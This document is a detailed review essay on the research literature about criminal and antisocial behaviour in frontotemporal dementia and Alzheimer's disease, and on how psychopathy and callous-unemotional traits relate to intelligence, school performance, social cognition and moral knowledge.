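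Alzheimer's disease starts in the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex, which people need to form new memories, so a patient in the early stages may forget that her sister visited. In early bvFTD, a patient may remember such a visit well but not mind that he insulted his sister.

### How often patients offend

Published estimates of antisocial behaviour in bvFTD range from 37% to 91%, according to Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*. Much of this variation is probably due to differences in how researchers looked for the behaviour. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of a San Francisco clinic for words such as "police", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They found criminal behaviour in 37.4% of 171 patients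 with bvFTD and 7.7% of 545 with Alzheimer's disease. These figures may be too low, because doctors may not have asked about every kind of offence.

In *Guilty by suspicion*, Diehl-Schmid, Perneczky and colleagues (2013) interviewed carers instead and found rates of 54% for bvFTD and 12% for Alzheimer's disease. Phan and colleagues gave relatives a questionnaire about 26 behaviours, including lying as well as theft and aggression. On that measure, 21 of 23 patients with bvFTD (91%) had behaved antisocially, compared with 4 of 20 with Alzheimer's disease.

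Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, pooled 14 studies and found average rates of criminal behaviour of 53% in bvFTD and 12% in Alzheimer's disease. In a fairer comparison, limited to studies that had measured both diseases in the same way, the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times as high in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's.

Most of the offences are minor. Among the San Francisco patients with bvFTD, 25 had stolen something, 14 had made sexual advances and seven had urinated in public. About 6% had been violent, roughly half of them only verbally. A 59-year-old woman returned to the same private property every day, although she knew she could face prosecution. She also enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce. An offence was the first sign of illness in 14% of the bvFTD patients, compared with 2% of those with Alzheimer's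 disease.

Doctors sometimes confuse frontotemporal dementia with Alzheimer's disease, but a Swedish study confirmed every diagnosis after death. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, found criminal behaviour in 42% of 119 patients with any form of frontotemporal dementia and 15% of 101 with Alzheimer's disease. Of the 50 offenders with frontotemporal dementia, 41 had offended more than once. The researchers knew each diagnosis when they read the records, which may have exaggerated the difference.

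Within the frontotemporal group, only 14% of patients with deposits of the protein tau had offended, compared with 59% of the others. Many of the patients with tau deposits had diseases that mainly affect structures deep in the brain, so the location of the damage may matter more than the protein.

### Moral rules and moral dilemmas

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested whether such patients still know moral rules. They compared 26 patients with the frontal form of the disease, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. Everyone rated 24 acts, such as selling someone a defective car, from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). The average totals were 62, 66 and 64, and the differences could be due to chance. But a patient could get a normal total while ranking the acts abnormally, for example by rating it worse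 to take the largest piece of pie than to sell the defective car.

The participants then considered two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless the participant hits a switch that diverts it towards one. Most people in every group said they would hit the switch. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Fifteen of the 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia (58%) said they would push him, compared with 23% of those with Alzheimer's disease and 19% of the healthy group.

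People who would push explained that they were saving more lives. The patients with frontotemporal dementia hesitated little over either dilemma and expressed no discomfort. Mendez and colleagues infer that most people feel an automatic aversion to pushing someone to his death, and that the disease weakens it. They found no difference in cognitive test scores between the patients who would push and those who wouldn't.

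Later studies don't all agree. Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, gave 50 scenarios to 13 patients and 19 healthy people. The patients answered normally when a horrible act would save several lives. They differed from the healthy group on scenarios that most people find easy, such as whether to leave a bleeding man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats. The researchers classed leaving him as "utilitarian", meaning it favours the best overall outcome, but leaving him is plainly selfish. If the result is real, it matches the patients' everyday conduct better than their answers to the footbridge dilemma do. However, the statistical test was lenient, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

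Patients also judge other people's acts oddly. Baez, Kanske and colleagues (2016) found in *Integration of Intention and Outcome for Moral Judgment* that patients were more tolerant than healthy people of failed attempts to cause harm, and less forgiving of accidental harm. They seem to give too much weight to outcomes and too little to intentions. So their moral knowledge isn't entirely normal, even if they can still say that stealing is wrong.

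### Kind reasons

A willingness to push the stranger might come from coldness or from concern for the five workmen. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients and seven healthy people about seven dilemmas. Some involved harming one person to help others, and some involved a personal sacrifice, such as donating blood repeatedly to keep a stranger alive.

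The two groups made similar choices. The patients explained theirs by talking about kindness and helping people, and they often said that deciding had felt good. They mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy group mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. Five of the seven patients said they wouldn't break a rule to reach a goal, whereas six of the healthy people said they would, usually with conditions. Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' choices came from prosocial values, and that feeling less guilt may have helped them be impartial.

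That is a reason not to treat every utilitarian answer as a sign of callousness. But it's easy to say that one would give blood, and the study didn't compare what the patients said with what they did at home. Their reasoning was also weak. The interviewers recorded 30 answers that patients couldn't explain properly even when pressed, compared with three in the healthy group. One patient proposed splitting a dose of medicine between two children, although the dilemma stated that a shared dose wouldn't work. The patients may sincerely hold these values, or they may be repeating moral phrases they learned long ago.

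### Trading shocks for money

Phan and colleagues tried to connect choices in the laboratory with behaviour outside it. On each of 82 trials, a patient chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the patient, but the shocks were sometimes for the patient and sometimes for another person. The choices fitted this formula:

difference in worth = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

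κ (the Greek letter kappa) measures aversion to harm. Suppose the more painful option brings $8 more and ten more shocks. A person with a κ of 0.6 values it at 3.2 − 6 = −2.8 and turns it down, while a person with a κ of 0.3 values it at 5.6 − 3 = 2.6 and takes it.

The gap between the two groups was about that large. After allowing for age, sex and general cognitive ability, κ for harming another person was 0.33 lower in the 23 patients with bvFTD than in the 20 with Alzheimer's disease. Patients with a lower κ tended to have a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and the adjoining orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Their relatives also rated them as more callous and self-centred, and reported more non-aggressive rule-breaking, but aggression was unrelated to κ.

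Some of these associations may reflect the difference between the two diseases, since the main analyses combined both groups, but the link with callousness also held among the bvFTD patients alone. The shocks were hypothetical and presented as such, so patients might have accepted them more readily than real ones.

The patients with bvFTD were also less averse to shocks to themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32). In Lockwood and colleagues' study, by contrast, people with vmPFC damage worked as hard as others for their own rewards but less hard for a stranger. Phan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people with bvFTD mind losing money and smelling unpleasant odours less than other people. The patients' indifference to others may therefore be part of a wider indifference to anything bad.

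### How much intellect is left?

Capitani and colleagues conclude that moral failures in bvFTD come from damage to particular emotional networks, not from general cognitive decline or poor executive function. The results in their table of studies are more mixed. In one study, executive function predicted how well patients understood whether someone had acted intentionally. In another, poor executive function and other difficulties in reading people could explain all of the patients' empathy problems except their lack of concern for people in trouble. None of the bvFTD groups had more than 37 patients, and many of the studies didn't properly control for how advanced the disease was.

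The patients' test scores don't support a claim of intact intellect either. Healthy people in these studies averaged more than 29 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point check of memory, orientation and language. The patients averaged 24.8 in Mendez and colleagues' study, which had excluded anyone with a low score, and 24.5 in the interview study. Phan and colleagues' bvFTD patients averaged 20.8 on a harder 30-point test, where 26 or more usually counts as normal.

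Van den Stock and colleagues gave fuller tests to patients whose symptoms had begun about two years earlier:

| Test | Patients with bvFTD | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| General screening (out of 30) | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| Words learned over five trials (out of 75) | 29.5 | 50.9 |
| Abstract reasoning with patterns (out of 24) | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| Naming pictures (out of 60) | 39.7 | 54.3 |

These losses are substantial and include the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure. More than half of these patients had damage mainly in the temporal lobes, which probably made their naming worse than is typical. Liljegren and colleagues write in their San Francisco paper that people with bvFTD often do fairly well on traditional tests of memory and even of executive function. Both can be true, because patients vary and a formerly brilliant person can lose a lot before scoring below average.

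Nobody knows how most patients would have scored when their conduct first changed, because they usually reach a specialist years later and researchers rarely have earlier test results. In the Swiss blackmail case that Karcher and colleagues describe, a psychiatrist noted memory loss only four months after the offences, and at two years the man couldn't hold a proper conversation.

He couldn't use a computer by then either, so the examiners thought him unlikely to send more threatening e-mails. Finnish register data suggest this course is common. Schroeter and colleagues report that people with frontotemporal dementia committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, men committed fewer than the general population and women about as many. Supervision and the loss of a driving licence may explain part of the fall, but many offences also require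 planning and mobility, which the disease eventually destroys. But about half of the Swedish offenders first broke the law in the second half of their illness, so the decline isn't universal.

### Apathy, disinhibition or loss of empathy

Apathy is the most common symptom of bvFTD, though it explains few of the offences. An apathetic man may leave his bills unpaid or ignore a sick wife, but he has little reason to steal.

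Disinhibition explains more. Liljegren and colleagues argue in their San Francisco paper that patients can understand that an act is wrong but no longer have the brain circuits to stop themselves. Mendez and colleagues' patients did somewhat worse than the Alzheimer's group on a go/no-go test, in which people must respond to one signal and hold back at another. Disinhibition fits the patient who grabs food in a shop or makes a sexual remark to a stranger. It fits the Swiss man's blackmail less well, because he made his threats in writing.

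His offence looks more like the indifference his examiners described. Phan and colleagues' results also suggest a role for indifference in rule-breaking, which was associated with low aversion to harming others. Aggression had no comparable association, and the researchers suggest that it may come from irritability and strong emotional reactions instead. Their measure of attention and executive function was unrelated to κ, but it came from a few items on a screening test and could have missed a real link.

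Compulsion may also cause some offences. The woman who returned to the same property every day seems to have been acting on a compulsion, and earlier researchers have connected some patients' stealing with compulsive behaviour. In the Swedish study, several patients could say when asked that their criminal behaviour was inappropriate, but they carried on and made excuses for it. Those patients were therefore not simply ignorant, but either disinhibition or indifference could explain their behaviour.

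### The contrast with Alzheimer's disease

Intellectual decline does not seem to explain the offences, because people with Alzheimer's disease score as badly as people with bvFTD, or slightly worse, but offend less often. In Phan and colleagues' study, they averaged 19.1 on the screening test, compared with 20.8 for people with bvFTD, yet far fewer behaved antisocially. In Mendez and colleagues' study, the Alzheimer's patients had worse memory than the frontotemporal group but still answered the footbridge dilemma much as healthy people did.

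People with Alzheimer's disease don't need good moral reasoning to behave well. Capitani and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which 25 people with the disease did worse than healthy people on an interview about moral problems, apparently because their abstract reasoning was poor. They also did badly on a four-deck gambling task, largely because of poor memory. Neither failure was related to behavioural disturbance.

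In the Swedish study, 56% of people with Alzheimer's disease behaved in socially inappropriate ways at some point, although many did so by urinating in the wrong place in a nursing home, probably because they were incontinent and confused. Confusion often explains their offences too. An 83-year-old woman took a pie from a shop without paying, after the shop had told her she could exchange an earlier one. Another time she filled a trolley with groceries for a food bank, found that the shop had no donation point, and wheeled the trolley out without paying to take it to a donation point across the street.

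The groups also differ in sex and age, which both affect offending. In Phan and colleagues' study, 91% of the bvFTD patients were men, compared with half of the Alzheimer's patients, and the bvFTD patients were about eight years younger. Men with dementia offend more than women, and younger patients have more opportunity to offend. But after the Swedish researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of criminal behaviour were still 3.5 times as high in frontotemporal dementia. A general loss of intellect therefore can't account for the difference, though the loss of a specific ability, such as holding back an impulse, still could.

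## Is intelligence really normal in psychopathic adults and callous children?

Hannibal Lecter, the psychiatrist and murderer in *The Silence of the Lambs*, is the best-known example of the brilliant psychopath. Decades before Lecter appeared, Cleckley wrote that the psychopath is "usually more clever than the average person", both on tests and in conversation (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*). Weak intellect can't explain why psychopaths treat people badly if Cleckley was right, but it might if they score well below average.

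### What the pooled studies found

Researchers express the relation between psychopathy and IQ as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing how psychopathic someone is doesn't help you predict their IQ. A negative value means that more psychopathic people tend to have lower IQs.

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, pooled 94 studies of intelligence and antisocial traits, with 46,784 participants. Psychopathy as a whole correlated with intelligence at r = −0.07. The correlation was slightly stronger for verbal ability (−0.12) than for non-verbal ability (−0.05).

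*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* covers 143 studies of the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards cold and calculating manipulation). The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.075, based on 34,253 people. For the other two traits it was about 0.02, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that none of the three traits is meaningfully related to intelligence, apart from a small negative relation for Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy.

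The two analyses produced practically the same number for psychopathy and differ mainly in their conclusions about whether it matters. They also share many studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

An example shows how small the relation is. IQ scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. At a correlation of −0.1, a little stronger than either analysis found, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy has an expected IQ of

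100 + 15 × (−0.1) × 2 = 97

That is three points below average, a difference too small to notice in conversation. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 42% of people this psychopathic would score above 100, and about 6% would score 120 or more, compared with 9% of the whole population.

A correlation of −0.1 means that IQ accounts for only 1% of how much people vary in psychopathy. If people became decent mainly by being clever enough to learn how, the correlation should be far stronger.

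The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence varied much more than chance would produce across the studies that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled. It was −0.19 in samples of women and −0.03 in samples of men, where the true value could be zero. The researchers suggest that men may differ less from each other in empathy, or that the many prison samples distorted the result for men, but they call these explanations speculative.

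### Charm and coldness

A total psychopathy score mixes traits that may relate differently to intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that intelligence had a correlation of −0.09 with Factor 2, which includes recklessness, and 0.01 with Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and affective traits such as coldness. These figures suggest that recklessness, but not coldness, is associated with slightly lower IQ scores.

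But Factor 1 has two parts with opposite relations to IQ, which cancel out when the parts are averaged. The interpersonal part, which includes charm and lying, had a correlation of 0.14 with IQ, while the affective part, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, had a correlation of −0.16. Someone two standard deviations above average on the affective part would therefore have an expected IQ of about 95.

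The result for callousness deserves more weight than the result for interpersonal traits such as charm. It held separately for verbal ability (−0.18) and non-verbal ability (−0.12). The interpersonal result was only just distinguishable from zero and did not hold for either kind of ability on its own, and *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found no relation between interpersonal traits and intelligence. Each of these figures comes from only about a dozen correlations, so they could easily change.

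Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that if charming psychopaths do score a little higher, this may explain Cleckley's impression. A psychiatrist could easily overestimate the intelligence of a fluent, confident patient.

The result for callousness weakens the case for a clean dissociation between intelligence and moral conduct, because callousness is the part of psychopathy closest to a lack of concern for others. Still, five IQ points are too few to explain why someone feels no remorse. The correlation also doesn't establish that lower intelligence makes people callous. Psychopathic teenagers may play truant or get expelled, and so miss the schooling that raises verbal scores, and some genes may affect both traits.

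### What prison samples do to the numbers

Studies of prisoners and studies of students could both underestimate the relation between psychopathy and IQ. A prison sample has few people with very low psychopathy scores, and a student sample has hardly anyone with a very high score. A relation looks weaker when a sample contains only part of the full range, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it's a poor guide to who scores most among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

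*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people in all. Their average score on Hare's psychopathy checklist was 25 out of 40, and their average IQ was 93. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was about −0.1 within most of the seven samples, but −0.32 when all the samples were pooled. If the correlation is −0.32, people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an average IQ of about 90, and only a quarter of them would score above 100.

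This larger figure may be misleading too. The samples came from different places, including a women's prison, youth prisons and a programme for detained sex offenders. If the people in one institution are both more psychopathic and less educated than those in another, combining the two groups will produce a negative correlation between psychopathy and IQ, even if they are unrelated within each group. The paper gives more weight to its analysis of over a hundred studies, and mentions that Watts and colleagues' results barely changed when they corrected for range restriction with a standard formula in 2016.

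Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found similar correlations in prisons and other institutions (−0.08) and in the community (−0.06). This similarity is only partly reassuring, because both kinds of sample leave out part of the range.

Prison studies can also miss below-average intelligence in psychopathic people, because researchers usually compare them with other prisoners. People with lower IQs are more likely to commit crimes, so these other prisoners may score below average themselves. Psychopathic prisoners can match them and still score below the general population. Psychopathic prisoners may even look relatively bright if many of the others ended up in prison partly because they planned badly and got caught.

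The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger than −0.07, but there is little reason to think it is as strong as −0.32. Even at −0.32, IQ would explain only about 10% of the variation in psychopathy.

A high IQ doesn't reliably keep psychopathic people from offending. In general, more intelligent people offend less. But among people with psychopathic traits, one study that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite found more violent offending in those with higher IQs, and another found no relation between IQ and offending.

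### Callous children

Antisocial children tend to have weak verbal skills. *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Academic Performance in Secondary School Students* (Bird, Chhoa and colleagues, 2019) reports that this holds even after researchers allow for poverty, ethnicity and how hard the children tried on the test. Antisocial children with high callous-unemotional (CU) traits usually behave worse than other antisocial children, so one might expect their verbal skills to be weaker still.

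Several studies have found that children with high callous-unemotional (CU) traits have verbal IQs similar to those of children with low CU traits. Bird and colleagues cite two, by Loney and colleagues and by Allen and colleagues. Many researchers infer that callous children lack the verbal deficit usually found in antisocial children, and must become antisocial for some other reason. On this view, a callous boy might get into fights because he doesn't care whom he hurts, rather than because he can't talk his way out of them.

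However, antisocial children with high CU traits can match other antisocial children in IQ and still score below healthy children. *Altered White-Matter Microstructure in Conduct Disorder* compared 17 young people who had conduct disorder and high CU traits, 16 who had conduct disorder without them, and 29 healthy controls. The two groups with conduct disorder did not differ in IQ, but both scored lower than the controls. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large IQ difference between the two conduct disorder groups.

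*Callous–Unemotional Traits and Intelligence in Children with Externalizing Behavioral Problems* (Fantozzi, Muratori and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies whose results conflict more directly. Loney's team found a weakness in callous children with conduct problems, but in non-verbal ability. In a large community sample, Fontaine and colleagues found that children with higher CU traits had lower verbal and non-verbal scores, but the relation disappeared once they allowed for behaviour problems. Another large community study found no relation.

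Many of these studies used shortened IQ tests. Fantozzi and colleagues instead gave the full Wechsler IQ test for children to 149 Italian children aged 6 to 14, whose parents had sought help for severe behaviour problems. About 85% were boys, and all had attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), oppositional defiant disorder (persistent defiance and anger) or both. The researchers excluded children with autism or an intellectual disability.

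The full test gives four separate scores:

| Ability | Average score in the sample | Correlation with CU traits |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 103 | −0.34 |
| Reasoning with shapes and pictures | 107 | −0.27 |
| Working memory | 89 | −0.05 |
| Processing speed | 91 | −0.09 |

Only verbal comprehension was still related to CU traits after the researchers allowed for age, sex, behaviour problems and the other three scores. Each extra point on the CU scale went with a verbal score about two points lower. A child two standard deviations above the sample's average in CU traits would be expected to score roughly 94, about nine points lower than a child with average CU traits. This is a much bigger effect than in the adult studies, though 94 is still an ordinary score. But the researchers had no information on family income or parenting, either of which could affect both a child's vocabulary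 and behaviour towards others.

A 2025 study by Murtha and colleagues used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a large American project that follows children as they grow up. Kyriakopoulos, Vrigkou and colleagues report in *Clinical research updates* (2025) that lower general cognitive ability predicted higher CU traits in this sample too. Murtha's team had only four questions for measuring CU traits, and few of the children had severe behaviour problems. They also list as a limitation that the study did not control for sex, household income and parental education.

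Children with higher CU traits were later more aggressive, both openly and in relational ways, such as excluding someone from a group. Cognitive ability did not significantly change this link, but it was associated with the kind of aggression. Children with higher general ability reported more relational aggression, so they may hurt people in ways that adults are less likely to notice. Children with better executive function reported less open aggression.

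Autistic children with high CU traits also tend to have lower IQs than other autistic children, according to *Callous-unemotional traits in youth with autism spectrum disorder (ASD)*.

The claim that callous children have no verbal deficit therefore looks too strong. Recent studies suggest a modest verbal weakness in at least some groups, although many callous children still have average or above-average scores. The best test of the two hypotheses would use children who have high CU traits, normal IQ and good homes, but none of these studies selected for all three.

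### Why school marks fall

Bird and colleagues compared CU traits with school marks in 437 pupils aged 11 to 14 at a state school in the east of England. The pupils filled in the ICU questionnaire, and the school supplied their marks on a scale from 1 to 9. Pupils with higher CU traits had lower marks in English (r = −0.16), maths (−0.18) and science (−0.22). The relation held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, social disadvantage and behaviour problems.

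The effect was small. Two pupils 16 points apart on the inventory, about two standard deviations, would be expected to differ by half a grade in English and a third of a grade in maths and science. In science, CU traits made more difference to boys' marks than to girls'.

Bird and colleagues didn't test the pupils' ability, so lower intelligence could explain some of this. But they cite an American study of 432 pupils, most of them struggling readers, in which those with high CU traits read less well even after the researchers allowed for IQ. In interviews, teachers also described pupils with high CU traits as able to do well but unmotivated.

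Such a pupil might underachieve for several reasons. He may not care what mark he gets. Detentions and disapproval may bother him less than they bother his classmates, so he has less reason to stop disrupting lessons and start working. Teachers may respond by being harsher with him and giving him less encouragement and feedback. He may also miss the emotional undertones of what he reads, although that can't easily explain poor marks in maths.

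These obstacles matter less in an IQ test, which consists of short puzzles. To get good marks, a child has to revise, hand in homework and put up with boredom for months. A child who doesn't care about the result may manage the puzzles but not months of schoolwork. He may also put little effort into the IQ test, and then his score will underestimate his ability.

Part of the relation between CU scores and marks, however, comes from an item in the questionnaire. Pupils get a higher CU score if they disagree with "I care about how well I do at school or work", and pupils who say they don't care about school would be expected to do worse there.

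In *The Influence of Antisocial Behavior and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Hwang, Waller and colleagues (2021) instead used a questionnaire on guilt and callousness. They followed 218 South Korean children aged 10 to 12 through a school year. Those with higher CU traits were less engaged with school throughout, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.52. Yet CU traits did not predict how the children's marks in maths or Korean changed. The researchers point out that East Asian culture treats diligence at school as a moral duty, which perhaps keeps even uninterested pupils working. The sample was also half the size of Bird's, so the study could have missed an effect as small as the one in England.

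### Reading other people

IQ tests contain few problems about what other people think or feel, but dealing with people depends on solving such problems. Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone believes, intends or feels "theory of mind". Knowing what someone feels is different from sharing the feeling. A con man, for example, needs to know that his victim is lonely, but he doesn't need to feel sad himself. Many writers have therefore supposed that psychopaths are good at reading people but don't care.

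Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants. In one common task, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In another, they read a story and say whether a character has made a tactless remark. More psychopathic people did slightly worse on theory of mind tasks, with a correlation of −0.13.

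The result was similar in adults (−0.15) and in children and adolescents (−0.11), and for judging thoughts as well as feelings. It also held when the researchers kept only the tasks that require people to separate their own point of view from someone else's. Interpersonal and affective traits had a slightly stronger relation to poor performance (−0.13) than impulsive and antisocial traits did (−0.11). So the cold and manipulative traits of psychopathy do not seem to bring any special skill at judging what other people think or feel.

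The evidence is weakest for people in prisons and psychiatric institutions, the group clinicians are most concerned about. The correlation there was −0.11 and could have been zero. In the community it was −0.17, but the two figures don't differ reliably. Most of the individual studies were also far too small to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size. That would take about 388 people, and some studies had fewer than 50.

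*Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* found that, among 92 autistic adolescents, those with higher callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognising fear but no worse at theory of mind. This suggests a narrower difficulty, but autism itself affects theory of mind, so the result may not apply to other callous children.

Emotional intelligence is a broader ability that includes recognising emotions, understanding how they arise and change, using them in thinking, and managing them in oneself and others. In *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*, Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 2,401 participants. All the studies used the MSCEIT, a test in which people solve emotional problems. The review excluded self-rating questionnaires because people are poor judges of their own abilities. MSCEIT scores had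 a correlation of −0.21 with psychopathy, which is stronger than the correlation for IQ or theory of mind.

Most of those participants were ordinary people rather than patients or prisoners. When the researchers removed the four studies that used Hare's checklist, the correlation strengthened to −0.28, so it must have been weaker in those four. MSCEIT questions also don't have right answers in the way arithmetic questions do. The test's publishers score responses by how well they match the answers of experts or of large numbers of people. Someone may choose an unusual answer because he doesn't want to comfort a friend, and lose points even though he knows what would help.

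The pooled results are easier to compare on the same scale as IQ, where the average is 100. For a person two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, they imply the following:

| Ability | Correlation with psychopathy | Expected points below average |
|---|---|---|
| General IQ | −0.07 | 2.1 |
| Verbal IQ | −0.12 | 3.6 |
| Theory of mind | −0.13 | 3.8 |
| Emotional intelligence | −0.21 | 6.3 |

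These losses can't simply be added up, because people with better verbal skills also tend to do better on the social tests. None of the losses puts the average psychopathic person outside the normal range. Psychopathic people therefore have normal intelligence in the sense that most of them score much as others do, but some of their abilities are reduced, and the largest losses are on tests that involve other people's emotions.

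Those losses may result from not caring. A child who takes little interest in whether her friends are upset gets less practice at noticing when they are, and may be worse at it by adulthood. The reverse is also possible, since a child who rarely notices distress has fewer occasions to be moved by it. Nearly all of these studies measured traits and abilities at a single time, so they can't show which came first.

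## Do people with these conditions still know right from wrong?

Psychopathic people do worst on tests that involve other people's feelings, and someone who misreads feelings may also misjudge which acts are wrong. This matters in court because in many countries a defendant can plead insanity if a mental disorder kept him from knowing that his act was wrong, but not if he knew and didn't care.

### The moral/conventional test

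Psychologists distinguish conventional transgressions, such as talking in class, from moral ones, such as hitting a classmate. Talking is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting would still be wrong. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children can tell the two apart from the age of three. They agree that a teacher can permit talking in class, but not pulling someone's hair.

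In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in British high-security psychiatric hospitals. He told them short stories about children breaking rules and asked whether each act was all right, how bad it was and why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The non-psychopathic men answered much as children do. The psychopathic men made little distinction between hitting another child and talking in class, and they were less likely to say that an act was wrong because it hurt someone.

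The psychopathic men in Blair's study said that talking in class was wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair had expected them to say that hitting was wrong only because school rules forbade it. He suggested that they couldn't tell moral rules from conventions, so they were strict about all of them to show they had reformed. But a man who knows the difference might also be strict about everything if he thinks his answers could affect his release.

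Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed the incentive to call everything immoral. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but IQ and some individual facets of psychopathy did.

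This is much better evidence than Blair's, because the sample was larger and prisoners couldn't improve their scores by judging more strictly. It still doesn't quite settle the question, because a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones upset other people, without thinking any of them wrong himself.

There are also doubts about Blair's original test. Its stories were written for children, and psychopathic adults seem to make the opposite mistake on them from psychopathic juveniles, forbidding most acts where the juveniles permit most. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would cause both mistakes. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and their colleagues asked ordinary adults about harm outside the playground, such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor when this was legal. Many thought that the officer's orders or the customs of the time affected whether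 this was acceptable. If healthy adults sometimes treat serious harm as a matter of authority, failing Blair's test can't by itself show that someone lacks moral knowledge.

Simpler ratings also differ little between prisoners with high and low psychopathy scores. In *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, imprisoned women rated how serious a moral violation each photograph showed. Their ratings were unrelated to their scores on Hare's checklist (PCL-R), but were lower on average than those of women outside prison. Comparing prisoners only with each other can therefore mislead here, as it can with IQ.

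Young offenders with psychopathic traits may know less about right and wrong than psychopathic adults do. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes a wider range of abnormal moral reasoning in these juveniles than in the adults. Their reasoning may mature later than other people's, or they may learn to give the expected answers.

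### Knowing without caring

The best-known statement that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge comes from Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They tested 14 psychopathic and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, along with 35 healthy men. Everyone read 21 dilemmas and said what they would do. The harm was impersonal in seven dilemmas, as in the trolley dilemma with the switch, and personal in the other 14, as in the footbridge dilemma.

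All three groups were more willing to cause impersonal harm than personal harm, and the groups' answers did not differ reliably. Yet the psychopathic men reacted less to a standard stress test, which raised the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in them. Cima and colleagues conclude that normal moral judgment doesn't require normal emotional responses, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

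The data don't fully support the study's conclusion. With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could have missed any difference that wasn't large. These men were more willing than the others to cause harm in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would help other people, and in four of those eight the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The researchers had IQ scores for only seven of the 14. Those scores averaged 82, so these men are poor examples of people with intact intellect. The dilemmas also didn't measure how much anyone cared, so that part of the conclusion rests on the men's crimes and their weak response to stress.

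Each dilemma ended with "Would you…?", which asks people to predict their own behaviour. A man can think he would push the stranger and also think it would be wrong. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) therefore asked 102 students both whether they would do each act and whether it was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the idea of knowing without caring better than the Dutch results do, though probably few of the students were very psychopathic. Among the offenders in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, total PCL-R scores were not meaningfully related to moral decisions, although scores on individual facets were.

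There may be a similar gap in how people respond to unfairness. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to punish unfair behaviour, especially when doing so meant giving something up. The findings suggest that they noticed the unfairness but put their own interests first.

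### What the pooled studies found

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 27 samples with 4,376 people. Some had answered moral dilemmas, and others had taken tests of moral reasoning based on Kohlberg's stages. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14. That would be the correlation if, for example, 57% of a more psychopathic group gave the unusual answer, compared with 43% of an equally large, less psychopathic group.

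The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, though the second figure could be due to chance. Even these small figures may be too high, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although that difference could just about be chance too. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

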